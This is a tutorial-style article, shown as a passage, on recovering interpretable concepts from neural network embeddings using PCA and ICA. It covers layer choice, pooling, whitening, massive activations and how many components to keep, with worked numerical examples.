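# Extracting interpretable concepts from trained neural network embeddings by dimension reduction

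## What is extracted, and from what

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples rather than from hand-written rules. Training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the program's answers fit the examples. The trained network may recognise zebras or continue sentences very well, but none of those numbers has a label such as "striped" or "past tense". Extracting concepts by dimension reduction is one way to find out whether the network has learned such categories. An analyst collects the numbers that the network computes partway through processing each input, reduces them to a few scores per input, splits the inputs at a cut-off on each score, and compares the resulting groups with categories that people recognise.

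As early as 1991, Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for reducing many numbers to a few, to follow how the internal states of a small network changed as it processed a sentence word by word. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count this work as part of the early history of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal computations.

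### Embeddings, directions and scores

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero, to produce its activation. All the activations of one layer for one input, in a fixed order, form the input's embedding at that layer. (Work on language models often uses "embedding" only for the vector at the network's input, but here it covers any layer.) An embedding usually has hundreds or thousands of entries and can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron in the layer.

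Suppose a layer has only three neurons. A direction in its space is also a list of three numbers, say w = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. An input's score on that direction is the dot product of w and the input's embedding, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A photograph of a zebra with the embedding (2, 0, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Geometrically, the score is the distance from the origin to the embedding's point, measured along w.

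| Photograph | Embedding | Score on w | Above 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | (2, 0, 1) | 2.0 | yes |
| Tiger | (1, 1, 2) | 2.2 | yes |
| Brown horse | (1, 3, 0.5) | 1.0 | no |
| Picket fence | (3, 0, 0.5) | 2.2 | yes |

Replacing three activations with one score loses some information. The second neuron, for example, responds strongly to the horse but has no influence on the score. A threshold of 1.5 groups the zebra, the tiger and the fence together. Both "striped" and "contains parallel bars" fit this group, and four photographs aren't enough to decide between them. If the fence had not been among the photographs, "striped animal" would have seemed a good name too.

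### The procedure

On real embeddings the steps are the same, only with more inputs and more directions.

1. The analyst runs a set of inputs through the trained network and stores their embeddings at one chosen layer.
2. A dimension-reduction method, such as PCA or its relative independent component analysis (ICA), finds a few directions in the stored embeddings, and every input receives a score on each.
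3. A threshold on each direction turns the scores into yes or no.
4. The inputs that pass the threshold form a recovered category.
5. A person, or another program, inspects the category and proposes a name.
6. Someone checks the name, ideally on inputs that played no part in choosing it.

A component is a direction that some method has found, while a concept is something people recognise. Claiming that a component matches a concept requires evidence, so the direction is only a component until the check succeeds.

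In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) write the core of this procedure as a formula. They split the network at the chosen layer into a front part h, which turns an input x into its embedding, and a back part g, which turns the embedding into the network's output. An extracted concept is c(x) = σ(π(h(x))), where π reduces the embedding to a score (or sometimes several numbers) and σ converts the result into a degree of membership between 0 and 1. A hard threshold is the special case in which σ jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off.

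The formula doesn't require a name, so a function that picks out zebras, tigers and fences qualifies even if no one has a word for what they share. The formula also leaves out g. The six steps use only the front part of the network, so they can't show that the network's answers depend on the score.

### With labels, without labels, or by design

Researchers call this kind of analysis post-hoc because it begins after training has ended and leaves the network unchanged. Its appeal is mostly practical, since a network that already works well may be costly to replace, as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The drawback is that training may not have arranged the embeddings in a way that suits human categories.

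Finding components without labels is one of two post-hoc ways to extract concepts. The analyst does not have to decide beforehand what to look for, so the method can find a category they had not thought of. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) note in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that people still have to label the discovered concepts by hand, and that some may be uninterpretable.

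The other post-hoc method is to train a probe. The analyst labels a set of inputs as striped or not striped, and fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from the embedding. A linear probe consists of a direction and a cut-off, like a thresholded component, so the two methods can find the same direction. The probe's direction comes from the analyst's labels, so it has a name from the start, but the probe can only find concepts the analyst has labeled. Because the probe is trained separately from the network, it may also predict the label accurately by using a correlation that the network itself never uses. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes this problem.

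Researchers can also avoid the search by building the model around concepts. The concept bottleneck models of Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) first predict a list of named concepts and then derive the answer from that list. Barez and colleagues consider such models the better choice when the relevant concepts are known, but they think methods that discover structure may be more useful when the concern is an unforeseen failure.

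### From naming neurons to finding directions

The most obvious place to look for a concept is a single neuron. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how closely individual units match concepts. They assembled images in which people had marked 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each unit of an image network, they found the regions where its activation exceeded a high threshold and compared them with the regions marked for each concept. They scored each match by dividing the area shared by the two sets of regions by the total area they covered. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04.

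That threshold is low. Freiesleben (2023) notes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that even the best examples shown reached only about 0.3, and that up to 37 different units in one network counted as detectors for "airplane". In a follow-up study, removing units lowered accuracy on the affected classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. It is hard to call a unit the network's representation of airplanes if the network recognises airplanes nearly as well without it.

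Another difficulty is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, a term that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) discussed in *Zoom In*, an essay on image networks. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *NeuronScope* (2026) found that the pieces of text that activate one neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B fall into several well-separated clusters of meaning.

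The superposition hypothesis is a popular but unproven explanation. It holds that a network represents more features than a layer has neurons, so features have to share neurons. But Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Some of the measured polysemanticity is also an artefact of language. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) applied standard scores to ambiguous words, and in about 57% of the input pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron, the two inputs shared a word form (such as "bank" for rivers and for money). Such a neuron may be responding to the word, though a shared word can't explain the example of lipstick and wild boars.

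There is also a mathematical reason to expect concepts to lie along directions that don't match any single neuron. Rotating every embedding in a layer and having the next layer undo the rotation leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so good performance does not require concepts to line up with neurons. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a layer of 256 units in a scene-classification network and repeated their count. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Training had therefore lined up some concepts with neurons.

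How far one can trust single neurons seems to depend on the layer. A neuron's activation function acts on each axis separately, which gives the axes a special status. No such function acts in a language model's residual stream, the running total that its layers read from and add to, so the axes there are arbitrary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that reproduces its choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The sets were about a hundred times smaller inside the multilayer-perceptron blocks, right after the activation function, than at the blocks' outputs. With a better way of ranking the neurons, about 200 were enough to reproduce the choice almost perfectly.

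Directions are still no worse a choice than neurons in principle, because every neuron is itself a direction. The first neuron in the toy layer, for example, is (1, 0, 0). Working with directions only widens the search, but it assumes the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that an embedding is approximately a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept in the input. Because of the counterexamples they list, Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

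Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), from Kim and colleagues, made directions popular. The user supplies examples of a concept, such as pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures. In some of their experiments, 30 concept pictures from a search engine were enough. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their embeddings, and the vector perpendicular to the boundary becomes the concept's direction. Unlike most probes, TCAV also uses the part of the network after the embedding. It calculates whether moving a zebra picture's embedding a tiny amount in the "striped" direction would raise the network's output for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it would.

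A classifier will produce a direction for any set of pictures, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and kept only concepts whose scores differed reliably from 0.5. Every later method that extracts directions needs a similar safeguard.

TCAV still needs a person to choose the concept, such as "striped". Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) removed that step with ACE, which cuts images into pieces and groups the pieces whose embeddings lie close together. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, treats ACE as the start of unsupervised work on concepts that are spread over many neurons. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) connected concept discovery to PCA and ICA. Fel and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance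 Estimation*, showed that the known extraction methods all solve versions of one problem. The embeddings are stacked into a table A, with one row per input, and each method finds two smaller tables whose product approximates it, A ≈ UV. The rows of V are the directions, and the entries of U are the inputs' coordinates on them. The methods differ in the conditions they place on U and V.

### What counts as a concept

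Researchers disagree about what counts as a concept. Schwalbe defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, and Lee and colleagues report that definitions close to human language are the most common. Others also require that a concept matter to the model's decisions. Barez and colleagues instead define a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts and "need not admit a natural human description". *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) uses the word more broadly still, for any cluster of inputs that produce similar activations in a neuron.

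If a concept is defined only by similar activations, almost any recovered category counts as one, and the check at the end of the procedure has nothing left to test. Requiring that people recognise the concept keeps the check meaningful, but may exclude components that are important to the network. Networks may rely on patterns that people don't use, such as Freiesleben's example of a fine texture typical of sweaters. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) criticise post-hoc methods for assuming that what a model learns will match human expectations.

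Räz (2023) argues in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that even a component that seems easy to name needs human interpretation, because a limited set of instances does not determine a meaning. For example, a network that learns to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars can acquire a unit that responds to airplanes, though "airplane" was never one of its labels. If a program picks the unit's name from a fixed list, as in Network Dissection, the right name may not be on the list. People who look at the images are not limited to a list, but the same region of an image fits many descriptions. The network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane.

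TCAV has the same problem because its concepts also come from examples. If basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction for "basketball" may be a direction for "orange". Adding oranges and traffic cones would distinguish the two. Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses and testing them on synthetic images in which the intermediate concepts are known. This can rule out the alternative descriptions that people have thought of, but some ambiguity will remain because other descriptions will always fit the examples.

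According to Freiesleben, part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or altering it changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. Comparing a recovered category with people's labels tests whether the component and the concept occur together. Testing whether the network uses the component requires changing the embedding and checking whether the network's predictions change.

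## Preparing the embeddings and choosing how many dimensions to keep

The embeddings form a table with one row for each input and one column for each activation. Before any projection, the analyst has to choose the layer, the inputs and how to rescale the columns. Each choice can change the components that a method finds.

### Which layer to read

Deeper layers tend to represent more specific things. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) studied four vision transformers, image networks that cut a picture into patches and process them together. For each neuron, a program chose from 20,000 common words the one that best fitted the images that activated it most. In the first layer, most of the reliable labels were colours, and in one model "green" described 19 neurons. By the last layer, colours had almost vanished, and objects, animals and plants were common. The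 number of different concepts per layer also roughly doubled, from fewer than 100. Textures were most common in the early and middle layers, so an analyst would start there to look for "striped", and near the end to look for "zebra".

Further training on a narrow task can remove concepts. Dorszewski and colleagues generally found fewer concepts in versions of these networks retrained to recognise bird species or blood cells, and the remaining concepts had shifted towards the new task.

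In language models, the middle layers are a common choice. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that early layers mix information between words, middle layers compress it, and late layers prepare the prediction of the next word. This would explain why tasks that use embeddings directly work best at intermediate depth. But the best depth varies by model. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tried three depths in each of three language models, and probes did best at layer 16 in Mistral-7B, layer 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, and the last layer in Llama-3.1-8B.

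Trying several layers takes little extra computation, because one run of the network produces embeddings from all of them. But an analyst who picks the layer with the most appealing components needs new inputs to check the result, because the original inputs already influenced the choice of layer.

### Which inputs to run

Dimension reduction finds differences between inputs, so it can't find a concept that doesn't vary in the sample. If every photograph shows a striped animal, no component will separate striped from plain. A large difference in the sample, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes, will take up a component whether or not anyone is interested in it.

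*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tested how much the choice of sample matters by applying three explanation methods, including TCAV and Network Dissection, with different collections of labelled images. The explanations depended heavily on the collection. Human labels constrain those methods, so the sample probably matters even more for methods without labels.

### Pooling over positions and words

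A layer usually produces more than one vector per input. An image network usually computes one for each position on a grid, and a language model computes one for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If the analyst gives every position its own row, a recovered category consists of image patches or tokens. To get categories of whole images or texts, the analyst has to pool each input's vectors into one.

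Averaging is the simplest way to pool, but it hides features that cover only a few positions. Suppose a distant zebra fills 4 of the 196 positions in a 14 × 14 grid, and those positions score 10 on some component while the others score 0. The image's average score is 40/196, or about 0.2. A faint grain that scores 0.3 at every position gets a higher average. Taking the largest value would keep the zebra's score of 10, but it would also pick up a single stray value.

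For text, another option is to use only the last token. In most current language models, a token's embedding can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last token can summarise the whole text. Results differ on which option is best. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for detecting environmental content in company-related text, while the maximum worked best for social and governance content. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that averages and maxima gave similar results and that the last token could be unstable across models.

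Agarwal's comparison is the broadest, with 19 ways of pooling and 17 concepts. The measure was the probability that a probe scores a random passage with the concept higher than a random one without it. A scheme based on windows of text scored highest, at 0.780, with plain averaging close behind and the last token at 0.764. The gap is small partly because six of the concepts were easy under every scheme. On moderately difficult concepts, the leading scheme beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11. Changing how the concept's direction was constructed had a much larger effect overall, about 0.15.

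The analyst should use the same option to find a direction and to score inputs on it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, applied them to every token and took the maximum score. The results got worse because a direction fitted at one position did not carry over to the others.

### Centring, scaling and whitening

Centring means subtracting the average embedding from every embedding. Suppose four inputs have the embeddings (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 2) and (10, −2). Without centring, the direction with the largest squared scores is (1, 0), and all four inputs score 10 on it. That direction describes what the inputs have in common, so it can't separate them. After centring, the first entry is 0 for every input, and the direction with the largest squared scores is (0, 1), where the inputs differ. Centring is therefore the usual choice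 for finding categories. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) leaves it out so that the plots show where the origin lies.

The embeddings can be scaled in several ways. Dividing the whole table by one number leaves every direction unchanged and is useful mainly for making layers comparable. Dividing each column by its spread stops a few highly variable neurons from dominating, but it also amplifies neurons that hardly respond to anything. Dividing each row by its length keeps only the embedding's direction, so a photograph with faint stripes and one with bold stripes may become indistinguishable if their embeddings differed only in length.

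Whitening goes further and gives every direction the same variance. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, describe the steps:

1. Subtract the mean μ from each embedding x.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together.
3. Find its eigenvectors (the principal directions, which are uncorrelated) and its eigenvalues λ (the variance along each of them).
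4. Project the embedding onto each eigenvector and divide the result by √(λ + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero.

Suppose two directions have variances of 100 and 1, and an input scores 20 on the first and 3 on the second. After whitening (ignoring ε), its scores are 2 and 3, so the input now stands out more on the second direction. PCA can't rank directions after full whitening because they all have a variance of 1, but whitening is a standard first step in ICA.

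Whitening scales up low-variance directions, some of which may contain only noise. Sarawatula and Klindt whitened the inputs of sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent each embedding as a combination of a few directions from a large set. For one common type, whitening raised the accuracy of single-feature probes from 0.757 to 0.812 but lowered the share of variance reproduced from 0.813 to 0.772. They suspect that the autoencoders used some of their capacity to reproduce noise. Small samples make this worse, because they lead to overestimates of the covariance matrix's large eigenvalues and underestimates of its small ones. Whitening divides by the square roots of these estimates, so it scales up the low-variance directions too much. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (2022) used shrinkage, a standard remedy that blends the estimated covariance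 matrix with one in which all variances are equal.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a handful of activations are so large that they dominate all the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, named them massive activations and found some that were 100,000 times larger than other activations. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the embedding, and only on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly change from text to text, so they contain little information about the text. The model uses them as constants and does not work properly without them.

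Activations are commonly classed as massive if their magnitude is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median, according to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). They typically appear in the early layers, stay roughly constant through the middle ones and shrink in the last few. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced them to a single entry in the input of one block. When that entry is extreme enough, the block's output contains massive activations.

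Variance depends on squared size, so one huge row can determine the first principal component. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that, for uncentred embeddings, the leading direction accounts for at least (M + αR)/(M + R) of the total squared length, where M is the squared length of the huge row, R is the sum of the squared lengths of the other rows, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the other rows line up with the huge one. If one token's embedding has length 1,000 and 127 others have length 10, M is 1,000,000 and R is 12,700, so the share is at least 98.7% even when α is 0, and centring would hardly change it.

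Real models come close to this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. In the small model Pythia-160M, it accounted for 5% of the variance at the input, 93% at layer 4 and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies, it stayed at about 4 to 5% in every layer, so training created the effect. A threshold on such a component may recover the category "first token of the text", which is accurate but of little use to anyone looking for concepts.

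Averaging over tokens does not remove the problem. If the first token always has an entry of 1,000, that entry adds 20 to the average of a 50-token text but only 5 to that of a 200-token text. The leading component may then sort texts by length.

The simplest remedy is to exclude the tokens responsible. Delisle and Tan recalculated the first component's share of the variance after excluding the first position, and again after also excluding special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text.

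| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

This solves the problem in GPT-2 and Llama but does almost nothing in Pythia and Qwen, where other tokens have massive activations too. An alternative is to drop every token whose embedding is unusually long. In another model, Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8% of tokens whose embeddings were more than five times the median length, and the first component's share at layer 7 fell from 99.7% to 2.9%. The cut-off needs checking at each layer, since a limit of twenty times the median worked equally well at layer 7 but removed nothing at layer 30.

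Analysts can also keep all the tokens and subtract the first component from each embedding, but any concept that lies partly along that component then loses part of its signal. Scaling every embedding to the same length is a milder change. A massive token's length then no longer gives it extra influence, though the token still lies far from the rest. All these changes affect only the stored table, not the values the network depends on.

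Image networks can have the same problem. Delisle and Tan found that the first component held 96.2% of the variance between patches in the vision transformer DINOv2, but only 4.0% in a version with registers, which are extra tokens where the network can store intermediate results. Some newer language models may not need a remedy. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to eliminate massive activations with a small change to the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), one version of this change reduced the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. Plotting the lengths of the embeddings before running PCA will show whether a model is affected.

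### How many components to keep

PCA can return as many components as an embedding has entries, and most of them will be too weak or too unstable to interpret. Analysts usually choose how many to keep by explained variance. If four components have eigenvalues of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the total is 10 and the top three explain 90%. An analyst may keep enough components to reach a fixed share of the variance, or stop where the cumulative curve flattens. *PRISM* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, used the flattening point and kept 128 dimensions.

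*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) treats needing few components to explain 90% of the variance as a sign of interpretability. This is risky because massive activations would let Qwen-2.5-7B reach 90% with a single component, giving it the best possible score.

The participation ratio avoids choosing a percentage. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

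PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. For eigenvalues of 4, 3, 2 and 1, it is 10²/(16 + 9 + 4 + 1) = 100/30, or about 3.3. Adding an eigenvalue of 1,000 to these four lowers the ratio to 1,010²/1,000,030, or about 1.02, although the other four directions are still there. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which keeping as many leading components as the ratio indicates typically explained 70 to 80% of the variance.

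The ratio comes out too low when there are few inputs. For P inputs and Q neurons, Chun and colleagues derived the approximation

1/estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true value

If the true value is 100 and Q is large enough to ignore, 100 inputs give an estimate of about 50, and 900 inputs give about 90. The approximation assumes embeddings of similar length, so it doesn't hold when massive activations are present. Chun and colleagues also offer a corrected estimator. A simpler check is to recalculate the ratio on increasingly large subsets of the inputs and see whether it levels off.

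The choice of rows can reverse how dimensionality appears to change across layers. Chun and colleagues used the last tokens of translated sentences in Llama 3 and found that dimensionality rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used all the tokens of each text, including the first, and found that the middle layers of similar models were compressed almost to a single direction.

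Intrinsic dimension is how many numbers it takes to specify a position within the cloud of embeddings, even if the cloud is curved. Points along a coiled wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, though PCA needs three components to describe the coil. The widely used TwoNN method estimates intrinsic dimension by comparing each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with its distance to the second nearest, r₂. When the intrinsic dimension is high, the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first. The estimate is 1 divided by the average of ln(r₂/r₁), so an average of 0.05 gives a dimension of 20.

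Measured intrinsic dimensions are far below the width of the layer. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) found peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models whose embeddings had 768 to 2,048 entries. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a peak in the intermediate layers of six larger models. Its value was highest for 100-word passages and lower for short sentences.

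The intrinsic dimension is at best a lower limit on the number of components to keep, because a curved cloud of points needs more straight directions than its intrinsic dimension. An estimate of 20 is therefore not a reason to keep 20 components. The estimate is also easily distorted. Chun and colleagues showed that noise can make TwoNN's result much too high, and *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that stretching one coordinate enough can bring the measured value down to 1.

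Stability is the criterion that best fits the goal of finding concepts. The analyst splits the inputs at random, fits the components on each half, and keeps those that appear in both. Two directions match if the cosine of the angle between them is near 1 or −1, since the sign of a component is arbitrary. When two eigenvalues are almost equal, say 2.0 and 1.9, the two components can mix differently from one sample to the next. The plane they span may still be stable, so it is better to compare planes than individual directions. Stability does not prove that a component is a concept, since the component created by massive activations would also appear in both halves.

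Keeping too few components can discard the concept. *Fresh in memory* (2025) examined a language model trained on one dataset and then on another. A linear probe on the embeddings could identify which dataset an item came from, but the two groups overlapped completely on the first two principal components. Even the first ten components explained less than 30% of the variance. PCA ranks directions by variance, and a concept can be easy to read from an embedding even if it contributes very little variance.

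Keeping too many components lets in noise. In *time2time* (2025), a study of networks that model time series, embeddings of market crashes and calm periods showed a clear pattern of similarities with 20 components, but the pattern blurred at 30, 40 and 50. The study judged the settings by how clean the pattern looked, so this is weak evidence that 20 is right. Extra components also add more pairs of components and concepts to test, and with hundreds of components and a long list of candidate concepts, some pairs will match by chance.

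With PCA, adding a 21st component leaves the first 20 unchanged, so the analyst can easily change how many to keep. With ICA and NMF, changing the number of components can change all of them, so the analyst needs to repeat the analysis with several different numbers.

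## Finding directions with PCA and ICA

PCA and ICA both replace an embedding with scores on a few directions. PCA looks for directions along which the embeddings vary most, while ICA looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one score gives no information about the others. Neither method uses human concepts to choose directions, so whether the directions match concepts depends on how the network has arranged those concepts in its embeddings.

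### Principal component analysis

PCA starts from the centred table A of n embeddings. The variance of the scores on a direction w is wᵀCw, where C = AᵀA/n is the covariance matrix. The method has three steps:

1. Among all directions of length 1, find the one with the largest variance.
2. Among the directions at right angles to it, find the one with the largest variance.
3. Repeat, keeping each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are enough components.

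The solutions are the eigenvectors of C, the directions for which Cw = λw, where λ is again the variance along w.

Software usually finds all the directions at once through singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors any table into three others, A = PSQᵀ (usually written UΣVᵀ in textbooks). The columns of Q are the principal directions. S has the singular values σ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and PS contains the scores. The columns of P have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so AᵀA = QS²Qᵀ, and the variance along each principal direction is σ²/n.

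PCA's first k directions approximate A with the lowest total squared error possible using k directions. This makes PCA a good way to compress embeddings, but a single component need not match a concept.

### Two concepts that PCA mixes

Suppose a network has learned two concepts, c₁ and c₂. Each equals +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. Each is present in half the inputs, independently of the other, and the network embeds an input as

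e = c₁(1, 0) + c₂(0.6, 0.8)

The covariance matrix has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, so PCA finds the directions (2, 1), with 80% of the variance, and (1, −2), with the other 20%. An input's scores on the unit vectors in these directions are 0.89(c₁ + c₂) and 0.45(c₁ − c₂).

| Concepts present | Embedding | Score along (2, 1) | Score along (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
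| Both | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.79 | 0 |
| Only c₁ | (0.4, −0.8) | 0 | 0.89 |
| Only c₂ | (−0.4, 0.8) | 0 | −0.89 |
| Neither | (−1.6, −0.8) | −1.79 | 0 |

A threshold of 1 on the leading component picks out exactly the inputs in which both concepts are present. If c₁ is "striped" and c₂ is "animal", the recovered category is "striped animal". The network has no direction for striped animals, only one for stripes and one for animals, but someone inspecting the category would have no reason to suspect a problem because it is clean and easy to name. No threshold on either component separates the striped inputs from the rest.

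More data would not help, because the example contains no noise and already uses the exact proportions of the four kinds of input.

### How ICA separates them

Researchers originally developed ICA to separate sources of sound (Musil and Mareček, 2024, *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*). Several microphones in a room each record a different mixture of the same voices, and ICA tries to reconstruct the voices from the recordings. With embeddings, the activations correspond to the recordings and the concepts to the voices. ICA assumes that an embedding e equals Dz, where the columns of D are the directions of the concepts and z lists their strengths. Both D and z are unknown.

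ICA begins by centring and whitening the embeddings. In the example, whitening divides the two PCA scores by √1.6 and √0.4, which gives (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₁ − c₂)/√2. The variance is now the same in every direction, so it can no longer help find the concepts. Whitening has also put the two concepts at right angles, so a rotation, here by 45 degrees, is enough to align the axes with them.

To find the rotation, ICA relies on the central limit theorem. A sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) than the quantities themselves, so the least Gaussian directions are the best candidates for unmixed concepts. One measure of this is excess kurtosis, which for scores y with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of y⁴ minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian. For a mixture y = ac₁ + bc₂ with a² + b² = 1, it works out as

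excess kurtosis = −2(a⁴ + b⁴)

The PCA directions mix the concepts equally, so a⁴ = b⁴ = 1/4 and the result is −1. A single concept gives −2, which is the farthest from zero any mixture can get.

FastICA, the most common algorithm, starts from a random direction w in the whitened space and improves it in rounds. With kurtosis as the measure, each round replaces w by the average of x(w·x)³ over the whitened embeddings x, subtracts 3w, and rescales the result to length 1. In the example, each round is equivalent to cubing a and b and rescaling them (ignoring the sign). A mixture that starts as 0.8c₁ + 0.6c₂ becomes 0.92c₁ + 0.39c₂ after one round and 0.997c₁ + 0.075c₂ after two. The third round removes almost all of the remaining c₂. An equal mixture would stay equal, so starting exactly from PCA's answer would not separate c₁ from c₂.

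Combining the whitening and the rotation gives one readout vector for each concept, (1, −0.75) for c₁ and (0, 1.25) for c₂. The dot product of (1, −0.75) with c₂'s direction is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so c₂ has no effect on the first vector's score, which equals c₁. In the same way, the second vector's score equals c₂. A threshold of 0 on each score recovers both concepts without error.

The readout vector for c₁ differs from (1, 0), the direction along which the network embeds c₁. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) therefore uses a "reading map" to calculate scores and a separate "writing map" to change embeddings. In PCA the two maps are the same because the directions are at right angles. Reading c₁ with (1, 0) in the example would give c₁ + 0.6c₂. A threshold of 0 would still work, but some scores would be only 0.4 away from it instead of 1, so the result would be less robust to noise.

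ICA has some practical drawbacks. The order and sign of its components are arbitrary, and each run gives a slightly different result because it starts randomly. ICA also returns as many components as the user asks for, up to the number of dimensions in the embedding. Musil and Mareček warn that if there are fewer concepts than components, some components will contain only noise.

### What the theorems guarantee

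In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues ask when a method is certain to recover the true factors behind a set of embeddings, up to their order and scale. They argue that a method unable to recover known factors gives no reason to trust it on unknown ones. For embeddings of the form e = Dz, they adapt two classical results:

| Method | Condition on the factors | Condition on their directions |
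|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal, non-zero variances | At right angles to each other, with length 1 |
| ICA | Independent, with non-zero variances and at most one Gaussian | Linearly independent |

In the two-concept example, the factors are uncorrelated, as PCA requires, but they have equal variances and their directions are not at right angles. Even if the directions were at right angles, the embeddings would have the same variance in every direction, so PCA could not distinguish one direction from another.

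Suppose we correct only the variances by making c₁ twice as strong, so that e = 2c₁(1, 0) + c₂(0.6, 0.8). The score on the leading component is then about 1.98c₁ + 0.70c₂. This is still a mixture, so PCA hasn't identified the factor. But the c₁ term is always larger in magnitude than the c₂ term, so a threshold of 0 recovers c₁ exactly. The other component recovers c₂ in the same way. The theorems are about scores, and thresholding a mixed score can sometimes still give the right category.

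Leemann and colleagues consider it unlikely that a real network encodes its factors at right angles. ICA doesn't require right angles, but it assumes the factors are independent, which is a stronger assumption than PCA's that they are uncorrelated. Two factors can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, as can happen when one is the square of the other.

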